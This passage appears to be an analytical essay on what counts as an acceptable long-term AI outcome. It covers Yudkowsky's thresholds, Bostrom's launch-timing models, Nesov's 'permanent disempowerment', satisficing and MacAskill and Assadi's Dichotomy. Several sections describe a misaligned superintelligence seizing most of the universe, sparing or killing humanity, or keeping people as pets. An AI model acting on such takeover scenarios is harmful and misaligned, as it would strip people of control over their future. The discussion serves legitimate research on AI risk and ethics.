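Yudkowsky wanted L on his list, and it could hardly ever have won under the original definition, which may also explain why he ruled that it counts. The phrase "will be said to count" sounds like a ruling on a bet rather than a moral judgement that the deaths would be acceptable. With L trading at about 2%, the ruling had little effect on the market. But because of it, the definition can't be cited as evidence that Yudkowsky thinks no good future could follow the deaths of billions.

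### A standard that asks only for survivors

About a year before the market, Yudkowsky set a far lower bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could carry out a "pivotal" task, meaning one drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He added that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

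An AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet this standard, even though it would kill 3.9 billion people on average. An AI that was certain to kill 900 million people would also meet it. The standard doesn't depend on the reachable galaxies or the quality of the survivors' lives.

"Okay" describes a result that would satisfy Yudkowsky, while the standard in *AGI Ruin* describes a gamble he would take because he thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everyone. If the alternative has a 99% chance of killing all eight billion of us, switching to a 49% chance saves four billion lives on average. Someone who thinks the alternative carries only a 5% risk would be foolish to take the same gamble, because it would raise the risk to 49%.

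He also thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain doom to any real chance of survival. Anyone who managed that could probably reduce the risk to below 5% with slightly more effort, so he saw no point in arguing about the exact number. He set aside trolley problems, the philosophers' puzzles about whom to sacrifice, for the same reason.

His remark about survivors assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would leave none. If it might spare some people because doing so would take almost none of its resources, a few people could survive, perhaps kept in something like a zoo, without anyone having solved alignment.

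### Bostrom's argument from the interests of the living

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out in detail what the best policy would be if only people alive now counted. He argues that because these people will otherwise die of ordinary causes, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease. This conclusion surprised many readers, since his earlier work had done much to make human extinction a serious subject.

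His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever

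(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Few people think the choice is between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die before they can benefit from it. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But a typical person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and they lose the benefit only if the launch would have worked, which is 80% likely. Waiting therefore also lowers their chance of benefiting by two points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best wait is eight months.

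More exactly, let m be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and n the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let p be the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which that risk falls, which is 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction. The best waiting time in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

The risk at the best launch date is therefore (m − n) / (m + r), however high it was at the start, unless it was already low enough to launch at once. This risk is 19% with 10% safety progress a year, 3% with 50%, and 69% with 1%. When safety improves that slowly, most people would die while waiting for the risk to fall, so under the model it is best to launch even though this would probably kill everybody.

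Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a 3% yearly discount on the future, for people who care less about distant years. The second makes life after the launch twice as good. The third makes each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

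| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With the discount and life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With all three complications | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These waits are fairly short, but when safety progress is slower, the length of the wait can depend far more on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, it is best to launch at once under the first model, but adding only the discount produces a wait of 29 years.

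In a later version, the speed of safety work changes over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress until somebody has a system that is ready to become AGI, then very fast progress for weeks or months as researchers test that system, then slower progress. A pause is most valuable during the fast period. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then waiting some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

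The best date also depends on who you are. An old or sick person may not live to see a later, safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date. Bostrom disagrees with the objection that people who reach 70 have already had a full life. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

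He doesn't recommend a policy on the basis of these models. He leaves out future generations and says that an analysis including them would have to come later. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, pushing research into secret military programmes, or becoming permanent.

### Do people only want to live longer?

Much of the criticism concerned what the models leave out. Replying to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people want more than years of good life. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and perhaps want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said he was examining only one part of a plausible morality.

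Oliver Habryka, another critic there, asked how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He argued that nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet there is little wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom answered that governments care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might ever live. That is true, but it doesn't answer Habryka's objection, because someone can care less about future people than about their own family and still be horrified by the thought of no future people.

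Even a little concern for later generations makes the wait before launch much longer. One reader rebuilt the first timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy in this example would still be 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it keeps nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions and depends on a sacrifice that many parents would readily make.

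Binder had already found such a gap in 2021. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then not reduce the danger, because such actors could respond by launching AGI sooner.

Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. Several readers feared that a nearly aligned AI, or one that obeyed a few powerful people, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's simplest model counts a failed launch as zero further years of life. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Yudkowsky's floor covers this possibility because it excludes "any other awful fates" as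 well as death.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. If superintelligence gave 1,400 years of life to 3,000 billionaires and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Another reader compared a 97% chance that everybody dies with the certain death of 97% of people. The simplest model treats the two as equally good. Most people would find the second monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable risk, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

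The models might also overstate how many lives would be lost by waiting. Ordinary medicine could slow ageing, and people who die during the wait could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He says that if we knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, launching in fifty years might make sense, since most of us could expect to be alive then. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because his argument depends heavily on how many people die while waiting.

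In the basic model, the risk falls during the wait, so the formula later gives a wait that is shorter by exactly the time that has passed. This answers a reader who worried that, because the calculation always covers whoever is alive at the time, a three-year wait would be followed by another three years, and so on forever.

Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he calls it paternalism to override them on the theory that they misunderstand their own interests. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because any one person could refuse, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had told Kulveit that in the surgery comparison the patient presumably makes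 the final decision, and that an analysis can inform it. But the decision about AI applies to all eight billion people at once, so if a majority voted to accept the risk, the rest would have to bear it too.

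## Whether a tiny share of the universe is good enough

Suppose a misaligned AI hurts nobody, gives people a comfortable home and keeps nearly everything else for itself. This future meets the floor, so only the 20% threshold can stop it from counting as okay. One reader of Yudkowsky's post about the market questioned that threshold, asking why 20% of the maximum would be okay and 0.00002% would not if "okay" is a subjective standard. Both amounts are far beyond anything we can picture, and the reader expected the smaller one to "subjectively feel great".

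If people use their share perfectly and value grows in proportion to resources, a future worth 0.00002% of the maximum would need only 4,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Those galaxies contain about 2 × 10^15 stars, or 250,000 for each person now alive. A future at exactly 20% would have four billion galaxies, a million times as many. Ending up with 4,000 would therefore mean losing almost all the attainable value, though they could still provide almost anything a person could want.

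### How other readers answered

The first answer to the question was "Scale sensitivity." Both amounts feel infinite to us, so we can't feel the difference between them, but the people living with the smaller share would know they could have had a million times more. The writer asked how you would feel if your own life could have been literally a million times better, and somebody had decided for you that both versions were good enough.

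Most people would be furious, but the loss of the extra galaxies is different because they would mostly contain extra people, and having them might not improve the lives of people in the 4,000 galaxies. Someone can resent losing a huge improvement to their own life without minding that a million times as many strangers will never be born.

Another reader imagined playing Russian roulette with a lottery ticket in the other hand. Surviving without winning the lottery is an okay outcome. The comparison works well if a near-ideal future was always unlikely, but badly if humanity would probably have got the galaxies by being more careful, because humanity would then have lost something it could have expected to get.

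Another objection was that a perfected human civilisation across hundreds of galaxies isn't obviously a defeat, and that it seems "fairly disingenuous" to count it among the bad outcomes when warning that AI will almost certainly turn out badly for humans.

This is a fair complaint against anyone who quotes a high probability of disaster without explaining what counts as one. It applies less to Yudkowsky, who published his definition along with the market. He also expects AI to kill everyone, so his pessimism doesn't depend on counting a happy future in a small part of the universe as a failure.

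### The premise that divides the two sides

The case that 4,000 galaxies are enough has three premises:

1. With 4,000 galaxies, everyone now alive and a vast number of descendants could live as well as they could wish.
2. More galaxies would allow more such lives but would hardly improve these ones.
3. A future is good enough if the people in it live as well as they could wish, however many others might have lived.

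The case that it is a near-total loss also has three:

1. The AI does nothing valuable with the galaxies it keeps.
2. People could have filled those galaxies with lives as good as the ones in the 4,000.
3. A good life adds the same value however many other good lives there are.

If the second set of premises is true, this future has lost 99.99998% of its possible value. The two sides can agree on the first two premises of each argument, since these are mostly about what would happen. They disagree about the third, which is about whether a good life that nobody gets to live is a loss, and whether a trillion such lives are a trillion times the loss. People who hold a person-affecting view will say that nobody has lost anything, while those who hold a linear view will say that nearly all the possible value is gone.

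One reader wrote that if welfare grows roughly in line with the number of galaxies, the 0.00002% outcome is far worse than the 20% one, "even though I personally would still be happy with the former". A person can be happy with their own life and still think the universe could have gone much better. Yudkowsky's threshold is about how well the universe went, while the person who asked the original question was thinking about how it would feel to live there.

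Another reader's intuitions fell between the two. This reader felt that the gap between extinction and getting a millionth of the reachable universe was bigger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth, which would make a millionth worth more than half as much as a fifth. The reader doubted that value is exactly logarithmic, because a pure logarithm makes extinction infinitely bad, but was clearly imagining some curve that flattens early, like the one on which 0.00002% of the stars gives 70% of the maximum value. The reader added that other people may feel differently.

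The premise that the AI wastes its galaxies also matters a lot. Cosmopolitan value needn't be human, so if the AI filled its galaxies with happy and interesting minds, the future could be okay even though people owned only 4,000 galaxies.

### A rule for when to stop looking

Yudkowsky himself called the figure "Arbitrary and personal." Given how bad things looked, he would "grab for that" if a future was worth more than about 20%. If it was worth much less, his reaction would be "Not okay keep looking."

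These phrases suggest a rule for when to stop searching for a better plan, though this is an interpretation, since he didn't develop the idea. On this reading, how good a future must be to be worth accepting depends on what is likely to happen if we refuse it. Suppose humanity can have a future worth v for certain. If it refuses, it gets the best future, worth 1, with probability q, and otherwise goes extinct, which is worth 0.

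Accept: v

Refuse: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

An outcome is worth accepting if its value as a share of the best attainable future, v, is greater than the chance that refusing it would lead to that future, q. A threshold of 20% therefore suits somebody who thinks that chance is one in five. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, 4,000 galaxies would be worth accepting only if the chance was below one in five million.

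Yudkowsky, however, thinks success is much less likely than one in five. If he puts q at 1%, he should accept any future worth more than 1% of the best attainable one. But "keep looking" may mean that refusing leads to another search rather than to a single gamble.

A slightly richer example allows for this. Suppose plans turn up one at a time, and each is equally likely to promise any value between 0 and 1. While we wait for the next plan, there is a probability d that somebody's AI kills everyone. Let R be the value at which accepting a plan is exactly as good as waiting. When the next plan arrives, we take it if it is worth more than R and otherwise go on searching, which is itself worth R. The average of these results is (1 + R²)/2, so

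R = (1 − d)(1 + R²)/2.

If the danger in each round is 10%, we should hold out for a future worth at least 63% of the best attainable one. If the danger is 62%, we should accept anything above 20%, and if it is 99%, anything above about 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real plans wouldn't be spread so evenly. But they show why someone would lower their threshold when things look worse, because the more dangerous it is to keep searching, the less we should hold out for.

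We can use a stopping rule to choose which plans to pursue now, but not to decide whether an outcome that has already happened is good enough. If an AI has taken the universe and left us 4,000 galaxies, we can no longer refuse that outcome, but we still have to decide whether to call it a success. A stopping rule should also change as the odds change, whereas the market's threshold is fixed at 20%.

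### May we settle for less than the best?

Satisficing, or choosing what is good enough over what is best, appeals to some consequentialists because always having to do the best seems too demanding. The reference entry *Satisficing* gives charity as an example. Giving 50% is obviously better than giving 5%, but common sense doesn't require it and so seems to allow satisficing.

In *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote 1984), Michael Slote defended a more radical view, that it can be rational to pick a worse option even when the better one has no extra drawbacks. Philip Pettit argued instead that there can be good reasons for a policy of satisficing, but that it is irrational to prefer such a policy without one.

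*Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley 2006) is the best-known attack on the theory. It considers several versions and objects that they all allow people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose the future is on course to achieve 90% of its potential, and somebody can press a button that cuts this to 20%. If any act is permissible as long as the result is worth at least 20%, they may press it for no reason. With a threshold of 0.00002%, they could permissibly throw away almost the entire future.

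None of the readers who thought 4,000 galaxies would be okay defended throwing the rest away. Bradley concluded that satisficers have to show that their theory is needed to solve some problem, and that some version of it doesn't permit the pointless prevention of good. One attempted repair puts the limit on effort instead of value, so nobody has to try harder than a certain amount, but people must do as much good as their effort allows. This version also has critics, but it does rule out pressing the button, because leaving it alone takes no effort.

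The repaired version still gives a sensible answer about the galaxies. People alive now might reasonably refuse to give up their own chance of a long life so that their distant descendants can have four billion galaxies instead of 4,000. They would have no such excuse for giving the galaxies away if keeping them were easy. Satisficing excuses people for not doing more, but it doesn't make the results any better. Somebody who gives 5% and somebody who gives 50% may both have done enough, but the second has done more good. A satisficer can therefore say that we needn't have fought for the other galaxies and still agree that losing them was a disaster.

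Bradley's objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's threshold if we read the threshold as a rule for when to stop searching. Someone following the rule settles for less than the best only because searching further is dangerous, which is the kind of reason Pettit asked for. They would take a better future if it were available without extra risk.

### A pension from AI

The idea of a small share as a pension comes from Yudkowsky himself, more than twenty years before the market. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed whether people should treat AIs well so that AIs will return the favour. He thought that any intelligent AI, even one whose only ambition was to build a 200-foot cheesecake, would cooperate with us as long as we had something it wanted or could hurt it.

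The motive disappears once the AI is powerful enough to do without us. From then on, it will be loyal only if its programmers built that loyalty in. Yudkowsky saw no reason why loyalty conditional on good treatment would be easier to build than unconditional loyalty, and he thought the condition added risks. One was that the AI would "pension us off" by giving us 1% of the galaxy, in exchange for having been its parents, and keeping the rest. He called this "a decent payoff but still below the optimum". He added that it would be worse if it came with another restriction that destroyed part of humanity's potential.

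Taken literally, 1% of one galaxy is 1/400,000 of the 4,000 galaxies that the later reader asked about, so in 2001 Yudkowsky spoke well of a far smaller share than the ones he rejected in 2023. The two judgements are compatible, because a pension can be a decent outcome for the people who get it and still be a tiny fraction of what was possible.

The reader who brought up the pension accepted that there are reasons not to expect one. In Yudkowsky's later analogy, leaving Earth its sunlight would be to a superintelligence about what giving away a couple of dollars would be to a billionaire, and billionaires don't send you a couple of dollars. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) found this compelling but mentioned a complication. Jeff Bezos paid to raise rocket engines from the Apollo 11 mission off the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian,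 so the public did get something from a billionaire, though it didn't get to choose what.

Nesov replied that even billionaires can't afford to help everyone who has as good a claim as you, whereas there is only one humanity, and it is an unusually prominent cause. This seems right, but it shows only that an AI with some concern for people could easily spare the resources to act on it. Nesov agreed that if an AI had no such concern, it wouldn't matter how little it had to give up to help us.

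### Safe, rich and powerless

Nesov thinks the most likely result, if AI development continues on its present course and soon leads to AGI, is what he calls permanent disempowerment. Humanity survives and lives as well as its modest resources allow, but never controls more than a tiny share of the universe. When a commenter asked for his odds, he suggested about 2% for humanity getting a significant part of the reachable universe, 20% for extinction and perhaps 1% for a future that distorts people's lives against their wishes. That leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment.

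He argues that once a superintelligence knew how to provide medicine, good government and technology, doing so would use almost none of its resources. Matter would still be scarce, because only so much of it is within reach. An AI that cared about us slightly would therefore give us plenty of everything except galaxies. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at four billion, following a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. On that count, a share of 0.00002% would be 800 galaxies rather than 4,000, which hardly affects the argument.

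Our treatment of animals seems to be evidence against Nesov's view. Humans have wiped out some species, enslaved others and made billions of farm animals miserable. Nesov answers that farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful, and that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. The species now dying out are mostly the ones that take a lot of resources to save. He expects AI to have the kind of concern for us that we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk.

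An AI's generosity could fall almost anywhere in a huge range and still leave humanity safe but powerless. One commenter called this outcome a very fragile equilibrium, because we would go extinct if AIs cared about us a little less, and they would share real power if they cared a little more. But keeping one solar system for people would take about one part in 10^22 of the reachable stars, while giving humanity a fifth of them would take 2 × 10^21 times as much.

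The early years are a better reason for doubt. At first, the AI would have only the Earth to build with, and people would be living on the raw materials it needed. Each year it spent working around them would also put a few more galaxies permanently out of reach. Nesov admits that a superintelligence unwilling to give up much might let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and the contents of the Internet. Humanity would still have a future, but everyone now alive would be dead, so the outcome would fall below Yudkowsky's floor however well people lived later.

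Writers disagree about what to call such futures. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and they consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" more broadly and gives human extinction as an example. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people probably wouldn't survive long after losing control. If so, a safe but powerless humanity is only a stage on the way to extinction. *Varieties of Doom* has a separate entry for missing out on an immortal and luxurious future.

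Some people object to using "existential" for a future in which humanity still exists. One commenter pointed out that a war is existential for a country if it might destroy the country, not if it might slow its growth. Someone replied that Bostrom invented the term to group together all the ways humanity could fail to achieve its potential, and that this group needs some name. Bostrom's definition is useful for people who care about the whole reachable universe, but it will mislead anybody who takes the word in its usual sense.

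Nesov's *Levels of Doom* (2025) recommends distinguishing between extinction, disempowerment and a truly good future. He thinks the word "doom" causes confusion because listeners interpret the middle case differently. Some assume disempowerment means everybody dies. Others already feel powerless and fairly content, so they don't see what would be wrong with it. He also argues that if AIs cared just enough to keep us alive, many of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting extinction would become reasons to expect disempowerment. Showing that AI might spare us therefore doesn't refute most of them.

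His own test for a good future depends on what people are able to become, not on a percentage. They must have the resources and freedom to become far more than human if they choose, "with no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A future in which they could become more impressive but would still be merely decorative would fail. People must also be able to stay as they are.

An outcome can pass either Nesov's test or Yudkowsky's and fail the other. If humanity kept 10% of the galaxies and its members could grow as powerful as any AI, Nesov might be satisfied, but on a linear view the future would miss Yudkowsky's 20% threshold unless the AIs also created something valuable. If AIs filled the universe with wonderful minds and kept the descendants of humans as contented pets, the future would easily meet Yudkowsky's threshold but fail Nesov's test. The floor would cover whether the pets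 had suffered an "awful fate".

People have a selfish reason to care about the galaxies they wouldn't get. Nesov says that a given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so a small share limits how far any individual can develop. It would also limit how long they could live, because stars burn out and energy eventually becomes scarce. Used at the same steady rate, a millionth of the energy would last a millionth as long.

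This weakens the premise that more galaxies would hardly improve the lives of people in the 4,000 galaxies, though probably not by much for a very long time, because a person with 250,000 stars has plenty of room to grow. Nesov himself notes that signals between stars are slow, so a fast mind would do best to keep its matter around a single star. People would reach the ceiling much sooner if all eight billion shared one solar system.

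Powerlessness might also be bad in itself, even for people who had all the matter they could use. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that people could live under a superintelligence and still control their lives. The laws of physics determine everything we do, yet our decisions are still our own. In the same way, he argues, a superintelligence could foresee our choices and carry them out for us without making them any less ours. This comparison answers the worry about control, but a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could later change how it treats us. Nesov also assumes that superintelligence will govern any future in which humanity survives, even if alignment succeeds completely. In his view, then, the good future differs from the pension mainly in how much of the universe people get.

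That is why he thinks humanity should wait. He argues that it could get far more of the universe by taking its time, and that it might be ready to build a superintelligence in as little as a thousand years. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies become unreachable, a thousand-year delay would lose 0.00002% of them, or 4,000 galaxies. The pension in the reader's question would provide the same number.

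The people alive now would mostly be dead by then. Nesov's answer is cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. He takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people who want AI quickly are really motivated by saving the living. This is unfair, because someone can badly want to live and still doubt that freezing works. One commenter doubted that a restored copy would be the same person, and worried that nobody would keep the freezers running through an upheaval. Nesov replied that the storage vessels need only a small top-up of liquid nitrogen every few days or weeks, and the commenter agreed that ruling out cryonics might have been a mistake.

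## Whether likely futures cluster near the top and the bottom

If nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, the choice of 20% as the threshold hardly matters, because any other threshold between the two groups would sort the futures the same way. Suppose 60% of futures achieve less than 1% of the attainable value, 38% achieve more than 90%, and only 2% fall in between. The chance of passing is then between 38% and 40% for every threshold from 1% to 90%. Clustering doesn't settle the dispute about 4,000 galaxies, though. On a linear view, a threshold of 0.00002% lies inside the bottom group, so it could still divide that group.

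The threshold matters much more if futures are spread out than if they cluster near the top and the bottom. *How binary is longterm value*, a forum post, plots several possible distributions of value, all with an average of half the maximum. If half of all futures are worth nothing and half are worth the maximum, 50% pass any threshold. If values are spread evenly between nothing and the maximum, 80% of futures pass a threshold of 20%, but only 10% pass a threshold of 90%.

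### Bostrom's OK outcome

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), long before Yudkowsky's market, Bostrom defined an "OK" outcome as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome.

Whether an outcome is OK for Bostrom depends on how much potential humanity must lose for the loss to be "drastic", and so an existential catastrophe. If losing more than 80% of the value is drastic, an outcome is OK if it passes Yudkowsky's 20% threshold, whether or not it also meets the floor. If only a loss of more than 99% is drastic, a future worth 5% is OK for Bostrom but not for Yudkowsky. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) defines a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction, which puts the threshold close to zero. A future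 in which an AI took over and created nothing of value, but conserved humans as we conserve giant pandas, would fall below it.

Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had argued in 2013 that an existential catastrophe is only one kind of trajectory change. EA Forum's *Trajectory change* defines the term as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. Beckstead thought people who care about the long term should look for good trajectory changes in general. Bostrom replied that extinction is largely all-or-nothing, and that perhaps "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track".

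Yudkowsky also commented on Beckstead's post. He wrote that Maxipok follows partly from threshold effects in the actual risks, and that these effects define "okayness". Killing the last thousand people on Earth is much worse than killing everyone except them, because a thousand survivors could start again. An AI that rapidly improves itself is another example, since it may end up controlling everything. Beckstead agreed that such thresholds matter, but thought the future might vary more smoothly in a world of many competing powers. The exchange may help explain why Yudkowsky was later content with an arbitrary 20%, since the exact position of the line would matter little if he expected few futures to land near it.

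### What Dichotomy claims

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the longer paper behind MacAskill and Assadi's post, turns Bostrom's condition into a precise claim called Dichotomy. The paper measures a future by the difference that life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, many likely futures have a value near zero, many others have some high value, and very few lie in between. Dichotomy also requires that nothing we do can move a future outside these two clusters.

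The paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing useful and x for the action. The gain is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the other futures better. For example, if an action raises P from 80% to 81% and K from 0.50 to 0.52, the first part is 0.005 and the second is about 0.016, so most of the benefit comes from improving the other futures. If Dichotomy is true, K stays at about the same high value whatever we do. The second part then almost disappears, and Maxipok leads to nearly the best choice.

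There are three serious arguments for dichotomy, the view that likely futures cluster near the top and the bottom. They appeal to convergence, a limit on value, and the superiority of the best uses of resources. The view looks doubtful at first because a dictator with permanent control of the world could apparently make the future almost anything from wonderful to terrible.

### Would good civilisations end up alike?

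Bostrom's remark suggests that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation that survived and kept learning would work out what was best and do it.

The dictator is a problem for this argument too. An immortal ruler might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his goals, he could make sure he never heard them. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future.

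Today's moral agreement is weak evidence that moral views will converge. People with very different values all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, they could pursue their ultimate goals more directly, and those goals may have little in common. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters might aim for undifferentiated bliss. If the blissful beings had hardly any wishes left, someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want might think they had almost no wellbeing. Forethought compares people reflecting on morality to two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

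Past moral progress isn't a reliable guide to the future. It often happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth might seem so strange that most people wouldn't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of mind produces them most efficiently.

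One reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should converge on similar views as they share information. The reader admitted that this wouldn't happen among people who simply care about different things, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. Forethought thinks that most people today are in this second group and want more of the things they already care about. If so, the reader's argument applies only to a minority.

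Wealth might make that minority larger. Most people have some selfish wishes, which money satisfies fairly quickly, and some moral ones, which can absorb far more money. As a simple model, let x be the money a person spends on themselves, y the money they spend on moral goals, and their satisfaction

ln(x) + y / 1,000,000,000.

This person hardly cares about morality and would spend their first billion dollars entirely on themselves. Beyond that, they would value each extra dollar more if it went to moral goals than if they spent it on themselves, so with a trillion dollars they would spend 99.9% on those goals. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even weak moral preferences could determine how they use most of the galaxies.

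But some selfish wishes are just as hard to satisfy. People may want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies, or own more than their rivals. Moral wishes can also be mistaken, and someone might fill the galaxies with temples to their god. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it doesn't suggest that generosity automatically grows with wealth.

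### What trade could add

A future might get close to the top even if only a few people aimed for the best outcome. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could get most of them despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

People could trade galaxies in the same way. Suppose 10% of people want to fill the universe with the best possible lives, while the other 90% want comfortable lives in the Milky Way and have little use for other galaxies. The majority could sell its distant galaxies to the minority in return for a larger share of the Milky Way. The minority would then fill nearly all 20 billion galaxies with the best possible lives, and on a linear view the future would be close to ideal.

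This trade works only because the two groups want different things. If the 90% want to build temples in every galaxy, the minority has nothing to offer that would persuade them to give up most of those galaxies. The minority then keeps its 10%, and if the temples are worthless, the future falls below the 20% threshold. Threats are another danger, as in Cederborg's example of the 1% who want to create a hell for everybody else. Forethought considers trade the most likely way for humanity to reach a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions.

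These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later revised this to nearly 10%, and then, after more analysis, to between 5% and 10%. As with Christiano's estimate for unaligned AI, the average only sets an upper limit on how many futures can pass a threshold. If no future has negative value, an average of 10% means that at most half of the futures in which humanity survives can reach the 20% threshold, and at most one in nine can reach 90%.

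### A limit on value

On a bounded view with a low limit, almost any decent civilisation that survived would be close to the top. This supports Dichotomy only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, many civilisations will end up far below it, and if it is so low that the world is already close to it, there is little left to gain by surviving.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that badness has no matching limit. They imagine a solar system full of beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. Its rulers could use a technology that would either end everything painlessly or make this hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is better only if the painless end is more than 90% likely. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to scale. Terrible futures would then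 span an enormous range below zero, and making one slightly less terrible could be more valuable than creating a utopia.

One reader doubted that the future would contain huge numbers of miserable lives, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that somebody creates to threaten others. Another exception is a mind that can't switch itself off, which a designer might build on purpose.

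The lack of a lower limit on how bad a future can be is a serious objection to Maxipok, because it gives us something important to do besides preventing catastrophe. It matters less for forecasting whether the outcome will be okay. A future worth −5% and one worth −5,000% both fail every positive threshold, so spreading out the terrible futures doesn't change how many pass.

### When only the best use counts

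The third argument for Dichotomy concerns what MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", which is whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, a civilisation that produces it everywhere will be near the top, while other civilisations will achieve almost nothing by comparison. The paper's exact version requires the other positive uses of resources to be, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best ones. The argument does not assume convergence or a limit on value.

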